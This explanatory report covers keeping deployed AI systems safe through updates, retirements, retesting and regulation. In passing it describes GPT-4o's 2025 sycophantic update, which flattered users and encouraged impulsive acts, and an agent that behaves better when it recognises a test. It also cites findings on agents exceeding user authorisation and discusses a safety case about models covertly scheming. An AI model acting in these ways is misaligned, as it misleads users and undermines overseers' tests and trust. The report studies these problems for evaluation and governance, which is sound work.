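On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had made earlier edits. Code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product did not catch the bug, which remained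 until 10 April.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

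The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. An operator that logged only the model's name would have had no record of them.

### Snapshots and silent updates

AI companies usually sell a model under two kinds of name. A snapshot is a fixed copy, often with a date in its name. An alias, such as "gemini-pro-latest", points to whichever model the company currently prefers, and Google moved that alias to a new model in January 2026. An operator that wants a stable agent should choose a snapshot. Even then, the operator can't inspect the model on the company's computers, so it has to infer any unannounced change to the snapshot from the model's behaviour.

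The best-known measurements of change in deployed language models come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had stopped writing out the steps, its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four, and it answered "composite" almost every time.

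Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in the models' behaviour but not a loss of ability. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, which tested only primes. On such a test, a model that switches from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite" drops from 100% to zero, so a new guessing habit looks like a loss of ability. The balanced test removes part of this objection, since a constant guess scores 50% and GPT-4 had scored 84% in March. The June model might still have managed the task with a different prompt. If so, an operator could fix the agent by rewriting the prompt, which is much easier than replacing the model, but the agent would give wrong answers until then.

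Later studies also found large changes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in conversations where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used 14 opening prompts, each followed by 20 turns, and graded harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing. They compared their tests from early October 2025 with another group's from mid-August, which used the same prompts and API name. The model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and about a tenth as much in October.

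ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both months, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test is unlikely to explain the ChatGPT-5 result. The ChatGPT-5 name was an alias ending in "latest", so the result shows how much the model behind an alias can change, but it is not evidence against snapshots. Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary chat window. A safety test of one would therefore have been poor evidence about the other, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched.

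Some model changes are improvements. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people to do harmful things. Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while the researchers were designing the test. In categories such as physical violence, the June 2025 version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. An operator would have had to rerun the test to learn this.

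There is less evidence that snapshots themselves change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot to grade an agent that adapts to its grades, and measured how strongly the grader influenced the agent. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain this, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, for example if it could no longer read the grader's replies. This is a single case, and outsiders will find it hard to check after OpenAI shuts the snapshot down in January 2027.

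### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw one update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's checks failed.

The update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested on its own. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is the entanglement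 Sculley and colleagues described, but between rewards rather than inputs.

Before release, the company ran four kinds of check.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody flagged sycophancy |
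| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users, so a model that harmed well-meaning ones could pass |

The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rate, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that fault would raise its thumbs-up rate.

OpenAI decided to release the update because its numbers were good, despite the experts' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night to mitigate it quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick response limited the harm and was possible only because OpenAI still had the old version.

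Afterwards OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small. Its account doesn't include a later check of how well it has kept these commitments.

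### Retirement on the supplier's date

A fixed snapshot protects an operator only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. The terms below were in force in November and early December 2026.

| Supplier | Notice | What happens to requests afterwards | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | The model no longer accepts them | GPT-5: notice on 11 June, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
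| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September, retirement on 30 November 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | In both cases they go to a newer model | Argon: notice on 1 December, rerouting from 15 December 2026 |

The minimums have exceptions. OpenAI can shorten its periods for safety or legal reasons, and it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months without saying why. Anthropic's dates don't apply on some cloud services, which set their own. In September 2026 Google said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later it announced that requests for 2.5 Pro would go to another model from 1 December.

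If the refund agent needs six weeks of re-validation after a change of model, sixty days' notice leaves about two and a half weeks to correct a problem and repeat the affected tests. Two weeks' notice would be too short even for the first round of tests. The operator can start before any notice arrives, but it must then guess which replacement the supplier will keep. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, so its users will have had it for nine weeks when the rerouting starts.

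For a safety case, a failed request is better than a rerouted one. If requests fail, the refund agent stops and customers wait for a person, but if the supplier reroutes them, the agent keeps paying refunds using a model that nobody at the operator has tested. Google says Carbon, Argon's replacement, uses the same request format, so existing software will keep working, but this does not show that the agent will still handle refunds correctly. Google's practice also varies by product, and it says that requests to a retired model on its cloud platform typically return an error.

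*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a supplier releases a new model version, the operator should suspend the affected agent, discard its old monitoring baseline and reinstate it only after fresh validation. The baseline has to be replaced because a monitor that compares the new model's behavior with the old one's can raise false alarms or give false reassurance. The rule would be excessive for an operator whose snapshot is still running unchanged, but it makes sense before a rerouting date. It can't help with a silent update, because the operator doesn't know when to apply it.

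Operators that have retrained a supplier's model on their own examples may lose more. OpenAI retires these models together with the base model, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs through its self-service system. An operator that had trained the refund agent on 5,000 past complaints might have to put its rules into the prompt instead and validate what is nearly a new agent. OpenAI is also due to shut down its testing tool on 30 November 2026, so some operators will have to move their tests to another tool.

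### Testing an agent again

Conventional software normally gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model chooses among likely continuations partly at random, so one run of a test reveals little. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier had changed something without announcing it, but a single failure could just as well be due to chance.

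Developers used to reduce the variation with a setting called temperature. Anthropic removed it from its API in October 2026 and Google deprecated it in July, so operators increasingly have to measure the variation instead.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much an update changes an agent:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome each version chooses. For the refund agent, the outcomes are to pay, to refuse or to pass the case to a person. D is the probability that the two versions choose different types of outcome. Unlike the negative flip rate, it counts improvements as well as new errors, so it can be computed without correct answers, but it only shows which requests someone should inspect. It also doesn't count changes within a type of outcome, such as paying $18 instead of $8.

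D needs a baseline because the same version can answer the same request differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2023 ChatGPT study reported disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0% between repeated runs of the same version. If the refund agent's answers differ on 7% of repeated requests, a D of 8% after an update is little evidence of change, while a D of 20% is clear evidence.

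Repeated runs also show whether a fault is consistent or occasional. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within what the user has authorised during long tasks, and ran each test four times. The overall violation rate barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it typically did so in about 85% of runs. Most of these faults were therefore consistent, but a single run would still have missed about one in seven.

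#### What the runs cost

Suppose the refund agent handles 99% of complaints correctly and the operator wants to notice if a new model lowers that to 98%, which would double the errors. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a standard calculation gives about 2,300 runs per version. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% would take only about 435 runs per version. Repeated runs of the same complaint provide less information than runs of different complaints, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

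Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Releasebot lists $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for input that Google has stored from an earlier step and $20 for output. If a long case uses 200,000 tokens of new input, 1.8 million of stored input and 100,000 of output, one run costs $0.80 + $0.36 + $2.00 = $3.16, and 2,300 runs cost about $7,300. If a person reads one run in ten and spends 15 minutes on each, the round also takes about 58 hours of staff time.

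Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. In the API, Argon became generally available on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. An operator that ran the full test on all four would spend about $29,000 and 230 hours, which is nearly one person's full working time over the seven weeks. Most operators don't need every new model and can skip some, but skipping doesn't help those whose current model is about to be withdrawn. The cost of testing is much the same for an agent that handles a hundred complaints a month as for one that handles a million.

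Testing only the cases that an update is likely to break would be cheaper. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for measurements that identify those cases, such as the change in the probability the model assigns to an answer, and found none that works everywhere. On one coding test, the change in probability worked much better for one update of the Qwen models than for the next. An operator can still reject a bad model after a few hundred runs, but needs to complete the remaining runs before accepting a good one.

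#### Tests that wear out

A test set also loses value with use. If its questions become public, they may enter the training data of later models, which can then give the right answers from memory. The operator's engineers can cause a similar problem by adjusting the prompt until the agent passes. Once every version scores 99%, the test can no longer show which is best.

*RADE* recommends running each update on a permanent regression set and on fresh cases. The permanent set allows comparison with earlier versions, and the fresh cases show whether good results extend beyond familiar questions. But nobody can run new tests on a retired model, so the operator should run its newest cases on the old model before the shutdown date.

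A model used as a grader can also be retired. Kirgis and colleagues graded their comparison of August and October with a dated GPT-5 snapshot that OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026. Anyone who repeats the study after that will need another grader, and will have to show that the new grader didn't cause any change in the scores. Keeping a sample that people have graded makes this possible, since both graders can score it.

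#### Models that recognise a test

The evidence is weaker still if a model can tell a test from real work. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of real cases but makes none when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. If the next model is no better in real cases but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the update appears to have removed more than half the mistakes. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

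The operator can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real complaints with working copies of the log and payment tools. It can also compare the agent's test results with its results on a random sample of real cases. If the agent does much better in the tests, the operator needs to explain the difference before relying on them.

### A safety case for a changing model

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The safety case rests on the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

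Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but couldn't establish whether its claim covered only the trained model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. The safety case also omitted the number of running copies and what would happen after an update.

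The reviewers therefore drew up their own model of the system, with 11 components. Two are human roles: the developer who sets the task and the reviewer who approves the work. The others are the scaffold, the assembly of prompts, the memory, the language model, the tool gateway, access control, monitors, logs and incident response. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. But prompts, memory and tools can give an agent knowledge about its surroundings that the language model lacked in the tests. On this view, a larger memory could undermine the claim about situational awareness even if the language model stayed the same.

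Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case for such a system list the events that require a new assessment, including model updates, sudden gains in ability, wider deployment and new information about threats. The case should also specify the model version, setting and measurable levels of ability beyond which it is no longer valid. DeepMind's case also covered "immediate successors" within four months, which the reviewers considered too informal. The relevant limit is the model's ability, which may rise sooner. The reviewers point out that planning and understanding other people's beliefs make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case requires the model to lack.

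The review doesn't show that DeepMind's internal controls were poor. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. Their criticism of the system boundary holds either way, because without a boundary nobody can tell which changes matter.

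The work took six people about one day a week for three months. If a safety case were valid for four months and a similar review began the day it was published, the review would finish one month before the safety case expired.

### What the EU code requires after a change

The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns some of these recommendations into commitments. Its safety chapter applies to suppliers of the most capable models. A supplier that signs gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

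The supplier must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a different pattern of use, serious incidents and near misses, and evidence that the earlier tests were less valid than they seemed. If the supplier deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must complete the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Each update includes a version number and a list of what changed and why.

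The supplier also updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

The code's triggers for reassessment are close to those that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Under the code, new tools and new uses can be reasons to reassess a model even if its parameters stay the same. But the code concerns large-scale risks, and the reports go to the AI Office, not to every business that uses the model. The 25-word instruction in Claude Code would almost certainly not have required an update, and a repeat of the GPT-4o episode might not either. A change that made the refund agent pay too many claims would not require one, so the operator has to detect such a change with its own tests.

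## Legal duties after deployment

The EU code is voluntary and covers only the most capable models. Makers of cars, medical devices and weapons face binding rules, but these differ on when a supplier may retrain a model without approval.

### When a change needs new approval

Suppose the delivery robot's supplier also sells its person detector to three other companies. One uses it in a robotaxi, one in a hospital monitor that warns nurses when a patient has collapsed, and one in a weapon that selects its own targets. The supplier retrains the detector on the 2,000 pictures of crouching people but changes no program code. Each customer now has to find out whether it is legally allowed to install the new version.

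#### Robotaxis in California

California has the most specific list of changes. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, a company must apply for an amended permit before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph
- adds a geographic area
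- removes a restriction, such as one on fog or construction zones
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

The application costs $3,275. For an ordinary car, it also requires 25,000 miles of autonomous test driving and a description of the updated safety case. The company has to wait for approval before it deploys the change.

Retraining is not on the list, so the robotaxi company could install the new detector without an application. It could even replace its whole driving model, as long as the cars kept to the same roads, speeds and hours. The Waymo update behind the school-bus fault changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, and a similar update would not need an application either. The list mainly covers changes in where and how the cars operate, and hardly covers new software versions.

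The speed rule also leaves a large gap. A car approved for 40 mph can go up to 55 mph without an amended permit if nothing else on the list changes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking force the car's braking distance would be 89% longer. The company can't raise the speed further in small steps, because the rule compares the new speed with the one on the approved permit.

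A company can easily restrict operation in an emergency, because the list requires approval to remove a restriction but not to add one. Hours are an odd exception. Read literally, the list requires approval even to shorten them, though a company could presumably just leave its cars parked.

#### Vehicle updates under UN rules

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A manufacturer must manage updates through an audited system and determine whether each update affects anything that an existing approval covers. If it does, the approval authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one.

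A robotaxi's person detector would be central to an approval of its driving system, so the manufacturer would at least have to assess any retraining of the detector. Nobody has settled how large a change to a driving system must be before the approval authority reviews it. In May 2026 the UN working group on automated driving listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

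The new UN rules for automated driving limit how retraining can happen. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the rules assume a car's software does not keep learning on the road in a way that changes its driving. Retrained software therefore has to reach the cars as a new release, which someone can test first.

#### The EU AI Act

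The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the supplier specified in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

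Suppose a hospital monitor is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Retraining it requires no new conformity assessment if the maker planned for that kind of retraining in the original one. Otherwise, whether it needs a new assessment depends on whether the retraining affects compliance with the Act's requirements. These include accuracy and robustness, which retraining nearly always changes, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't specify how large the effect must be or whether an improvement counts. The maker judges this first, and it has an interest in finding that nothing important has changed.

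The Act excludes military systems, including the weapon. Most of its requirements also do not apply directly to cars that need type approval, such as the robotaxi.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a supplier should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

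#### Medical devices in the United States

The maker of a cleared medical device generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the monitor to detect the crouching patients it misses is meant to have such an effect.

Since December 2022, American law has let the maker get approval for such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will carry them out and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates will reach users. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without another submission.

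A plan for the monitor might allow retraining on new recordings from the same type of camera. The new version would have to detect at least 99% of collapsed patients in 5,000 recordings kept out of training, and do no worse than the original for patients in wheelchairs. If it failed either test, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker would have to file a new submission if it also wanted the monitor to diagnose seizures, because that is a different use.

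An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, before Congress had written such plans into law.

#### Autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 separates testing from approval. It requires further testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, including regression tests of critical safety features.

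Senior officials also review certain autonomous weapons before development and before use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier review no longer applies. The retrained detector would need the tests, but probably not a new senior review if the weapon's targets and missions stayed the same. The directive is stricter than California's list in one respect, because it requires testing for every software change, but the department evaluates its own weapons.

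#### The same retraining under five rules

| Rule | When a new approval is necessary | Result for the retrained detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Article 3.8 | The company makes one of seven listed changes | No application |
| UN Regulation 156 | The update affects something an approval covers | The manufacturer assesses it, and the authority may have to extend the approval |
| EU AI Act | The change was unplanned, and it affects compliance or alters the purpose | New assessment, unless the maker planned the change or can show that compliance is unaffected |
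| FDA | The change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and no authorised plan covers it | New submission, unless a plan covers it |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon differs substantially from the one officials reviewed | New tests, but probably no new senior review |

If the robotaxi company instead leaves the detector alone and starts service in a new county, California requires an application, 25,000 test miles and approval. Regulation 156 would not apply, because there is no software update. A company that relied on either rule alone would miss some changes that can take a system outside its safety case.

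### Does re-approval deter safety fixes?

Many engineers would object that a strict approval rule makes products more dangerous, because the old version stays in service with a known fault while the regulator reviews the fix. A supplier that expects a long review may also postpone small fixes or skip them.

In California, the department has 30 business days to tell a company whether its application is complete and another 30 to send a list of corrections, so a company could wait 12 weeks to learn what to correct. The department also can't approve an application for driverless cars until 30 days after a public notice. Waymo took 18 days to install its school-bus hotfix across the fleet after deciding to issue it. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 24 million miles with the fault during a 12-week wait. California avoids this delay by not requiring approval for software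 fixes.

Another California rule may discourage companies from reporting faults. The department can immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. A company that files a recall before it has a remedy therefore risks having its vehicles suspended, a risk it could avoid by repairing them first.

Supporters of pre-approval can reply that agreeing on changes in advance avoids most of the delay. The regulator reviews the method once, and each retrained model that passes the agreed tests can be deployed immediately. The FDA's plans work this way, and the AI Act's exception for planned changes has a similar effect.

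The reply is convincing for routine retraining. A maker can foresee that its monitor will miss some body positions, and can plan to collect more pictures of them. The reply is less convincing for emergencies, because the most urgent faults are often unforeseen. Before September 2025, Waymo would have had little reason to write a plan for cars that drove past a school bus to make way for it. For such a fault, a supplier needs to be able to restrict operation at once and submit a narrow fix for quick review.

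An advance plan also needs to limit how far performance can decline over successive updates. Suppose each new version of the monitor is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than its predecessor at detecting patients in wheelchairs. After eight updates, it could be four points worse than the version the regulator reviewed, even though every update passed its test. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor prevents this.

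In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" to a UN expert group (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The system would cover how a manufacturer handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors operation. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would not need re-approval for model updates.

The Dutch approach of auditing the organisation would remove more of the delay than the FDA's plans, but the regulator would learn less about any particular update. An FDA plan contains tests and limits for one device, whereas an audited organisation can follow its process and still release a bad version. Waymo, for example, has an elaborate release process but still released software with the school-bus fault. The Dutch approach would be safer if manufacturers also had to agree test limits for each model and send the results to the authority.

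### What suppliers must monitor and report

If a company can change its software without approval, regulators depend on what it reports afterwards.

#### The UN rules and when they apply

The rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China.

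Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries of the relevant treaty on 30 July. Under the formal notice, it becomes law unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

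The global regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member country is expected to start that process, and to notify the forum if it can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. China told a UN working party in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

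Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained this in a session summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and audits that a company uses to control risk. The car must meet the standard of a "competent and careful human driver".

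Sandhu and colleagues report that, after deployment, manufacturers must notify the authorities promptly of critical events, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Critical events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, driving outside the operational design domain and unauthorised modifications. Either of the last two would put a car outside its safety case even if nobody was hurt.

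These duties could reveal problems that a crash count misses, but they depend on definitions that are still unclear. A British paper from October lists faults in the text, including a self-contradictory definition of "critical occurrence" and thresholds that interact badly with the categories of reportable event. Another paper identifies requirements that have no corresponding assessment method. A manufacturer and a regulator could interpret the same near-collision differently, each with some support in the text.

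Official guidance should help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible date for adopting it. If Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January, manufacturers will have to work from a draft for at least a month.

#### Amendments under discussion

The working group has already begun a second phase of work, planned for 2026 to 2028. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a set of possible amendments that the European Commission presented in October. They include:

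- a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet
- separate responsibilities for the company that designs a driving system and the one that operates it
- measurable criteria for deciding which events to report
- leading safety performance indicators
- a required route from monitoring results to repairs and a review of the approval

The last item would make the biggest difference to maintenance. A regulator that receives a report of 50 cars in closed freeway lanes needs a rule for deciding whether the approval still holds. Without one, the company can keep meeting its annual reporting duty while the fault remains. The split between designer and operator also matters, because an operator may see a fault that only the designer can repair.

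The European Commission also presented research on leading indicators, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, an estimate of how soon two vehicles will hit each other, had an AUROC of 0.832.

That is a good result for such simple measures, but it doesn't show where to set an alarm. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real ones. The data also comes from human drivers, so the results may not apply to automated cars. The European Commission plans to test the indicators on more data, including field data.

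Japan raised a problem that may be harder to solve with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting the sensors to choosing what to do. Japan warned that investigators may find it hard to reproduce such a system's decisions or identify the root cause of an accident. Change impact analysis would also be of little use, because retraining the model could affect every part of the driving. Japan has proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then change the text.

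Members will discuss safety cases and in-service monitoring again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. The United States is moving more slowly. NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on maintenance and continuous safety monitoring.

#### California's reports

California adopted its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others start later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

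| Information | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Crash reports | The federal deadlines, which continue in California even if NHTSA withdraws its reporting order |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Every quarter |
| Immobilised driverless vehicles | Every quarter |
| System failures that make a person take over, for cars that still need one | Every quarter |
| Safety defects | The day the company reports them to NHTSA |
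| Police notices of traffic violations, since 1 July 2026 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the case as urgent |

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies did not publish their mileage. With mileage and crash reports from every permit holder, California can compare their rates. But the rule requires mileage by vehicle, not by software version, so the department can't tell from the mileage reports alone whether a new release crashes more often than the old one. It can ask for the version number when it investigates an incident.

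The reports on immobilised vehicles cover problems that crash counts miss, such as blocked fire engines. The police notices provide evidence from outside the company and give officers a way to record a violation by a car that has no driver to ticket.

The California DMV has dropped its count of how often a car left autonomous mode during testing. The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this count included precautionary and routine interventions and provided little useful information about safety. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably instead. The change should reduce noise, although each company now has to decide which interventions count as failures.

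A company must submit a year of hard-braking data when it first applies to run a commercial service, but the deployment rules do not require braking events in its regular reports. The state therefore loses a possible early warning when the cars start carrying the public.

The department writes that manufacturers must refine a safety case throughout the system's life, and it removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case. But the deployment rules require a new description of the safety case only when a manufacturer applies for a permit or an amendment, and a deployment permit has no expiry date. A company that stays in the same area could replace its software many times without showing the department how the safety argument has changed.

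The department can suspend or revoke a company's permit, or restrict it if the problem is less serious. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately reduce the fleet, the hours or the operating area, or require a safety driver. A company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem, but the rules do not specify how much data is enough.

Companies must also certify that they will provide software updates at least once a year or as needed for safety, and by the date when any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. They need a process for updating maps as roads change. For privately owned cars, a manufacturer may not let the driving system operate on public roads until the car has every such update the manufacturer has validated and released. This rule avoids a weakness of Tesla's Autopilot remedy, parts of which owners could decline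 or reverse.

#### Monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies. For the hospital models that Kopanitsa studied, a reasonable plan would have included calibration as well as AUROC, since calibration declined first.

Suppliers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and within 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices mostly follow their own incident rules. A slow loss of accuracy may never produce a recognisable serious incident, so the quality of the monitoring plan matters more there than the reporting deadline. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk requirements, which the Commission proposed to postpone.

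### How long support must last

A support period is how long a supplier commits to correcting and updating a system. Few laws set a minimum, and the main European law that does excludes most of the systems in which a fault is likely to kill someone.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software or a data connection. Manufacturers must deal with security vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also show buyers the month and year support ends. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

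The delivery robot would probably fall under the Act. If someone found a way to take control of it over the internet in its fourth year, the supplier would have to fix the vulnerability. But the Act covers security, and a detector that misses crouching people has a safety fault, which can cause harm without an attacker. The supplier could therefore meet its duties under the Act without fixing the detector.

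The Act excludes medical devices, type-approved vehicles, certified aviation products and products made only for defence, so it does not cover the robotaxi, the hospital monitor or the weapon. These products have their own safety laws, which do not set the same five-year minimum. A language model that customers reach only through an API is usually a service rather than a product, so its retirement date depends mainly on the supplier's terms.

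#### When the maker stops

The Argus II shows what can happen to people who can't switch to another product when support ends. It was a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision, using a camera on a pair of glasses and a small computer. More than 350 people received one. The maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. Strickland and Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that patients were left with implants that nobody would repair or upgrade.

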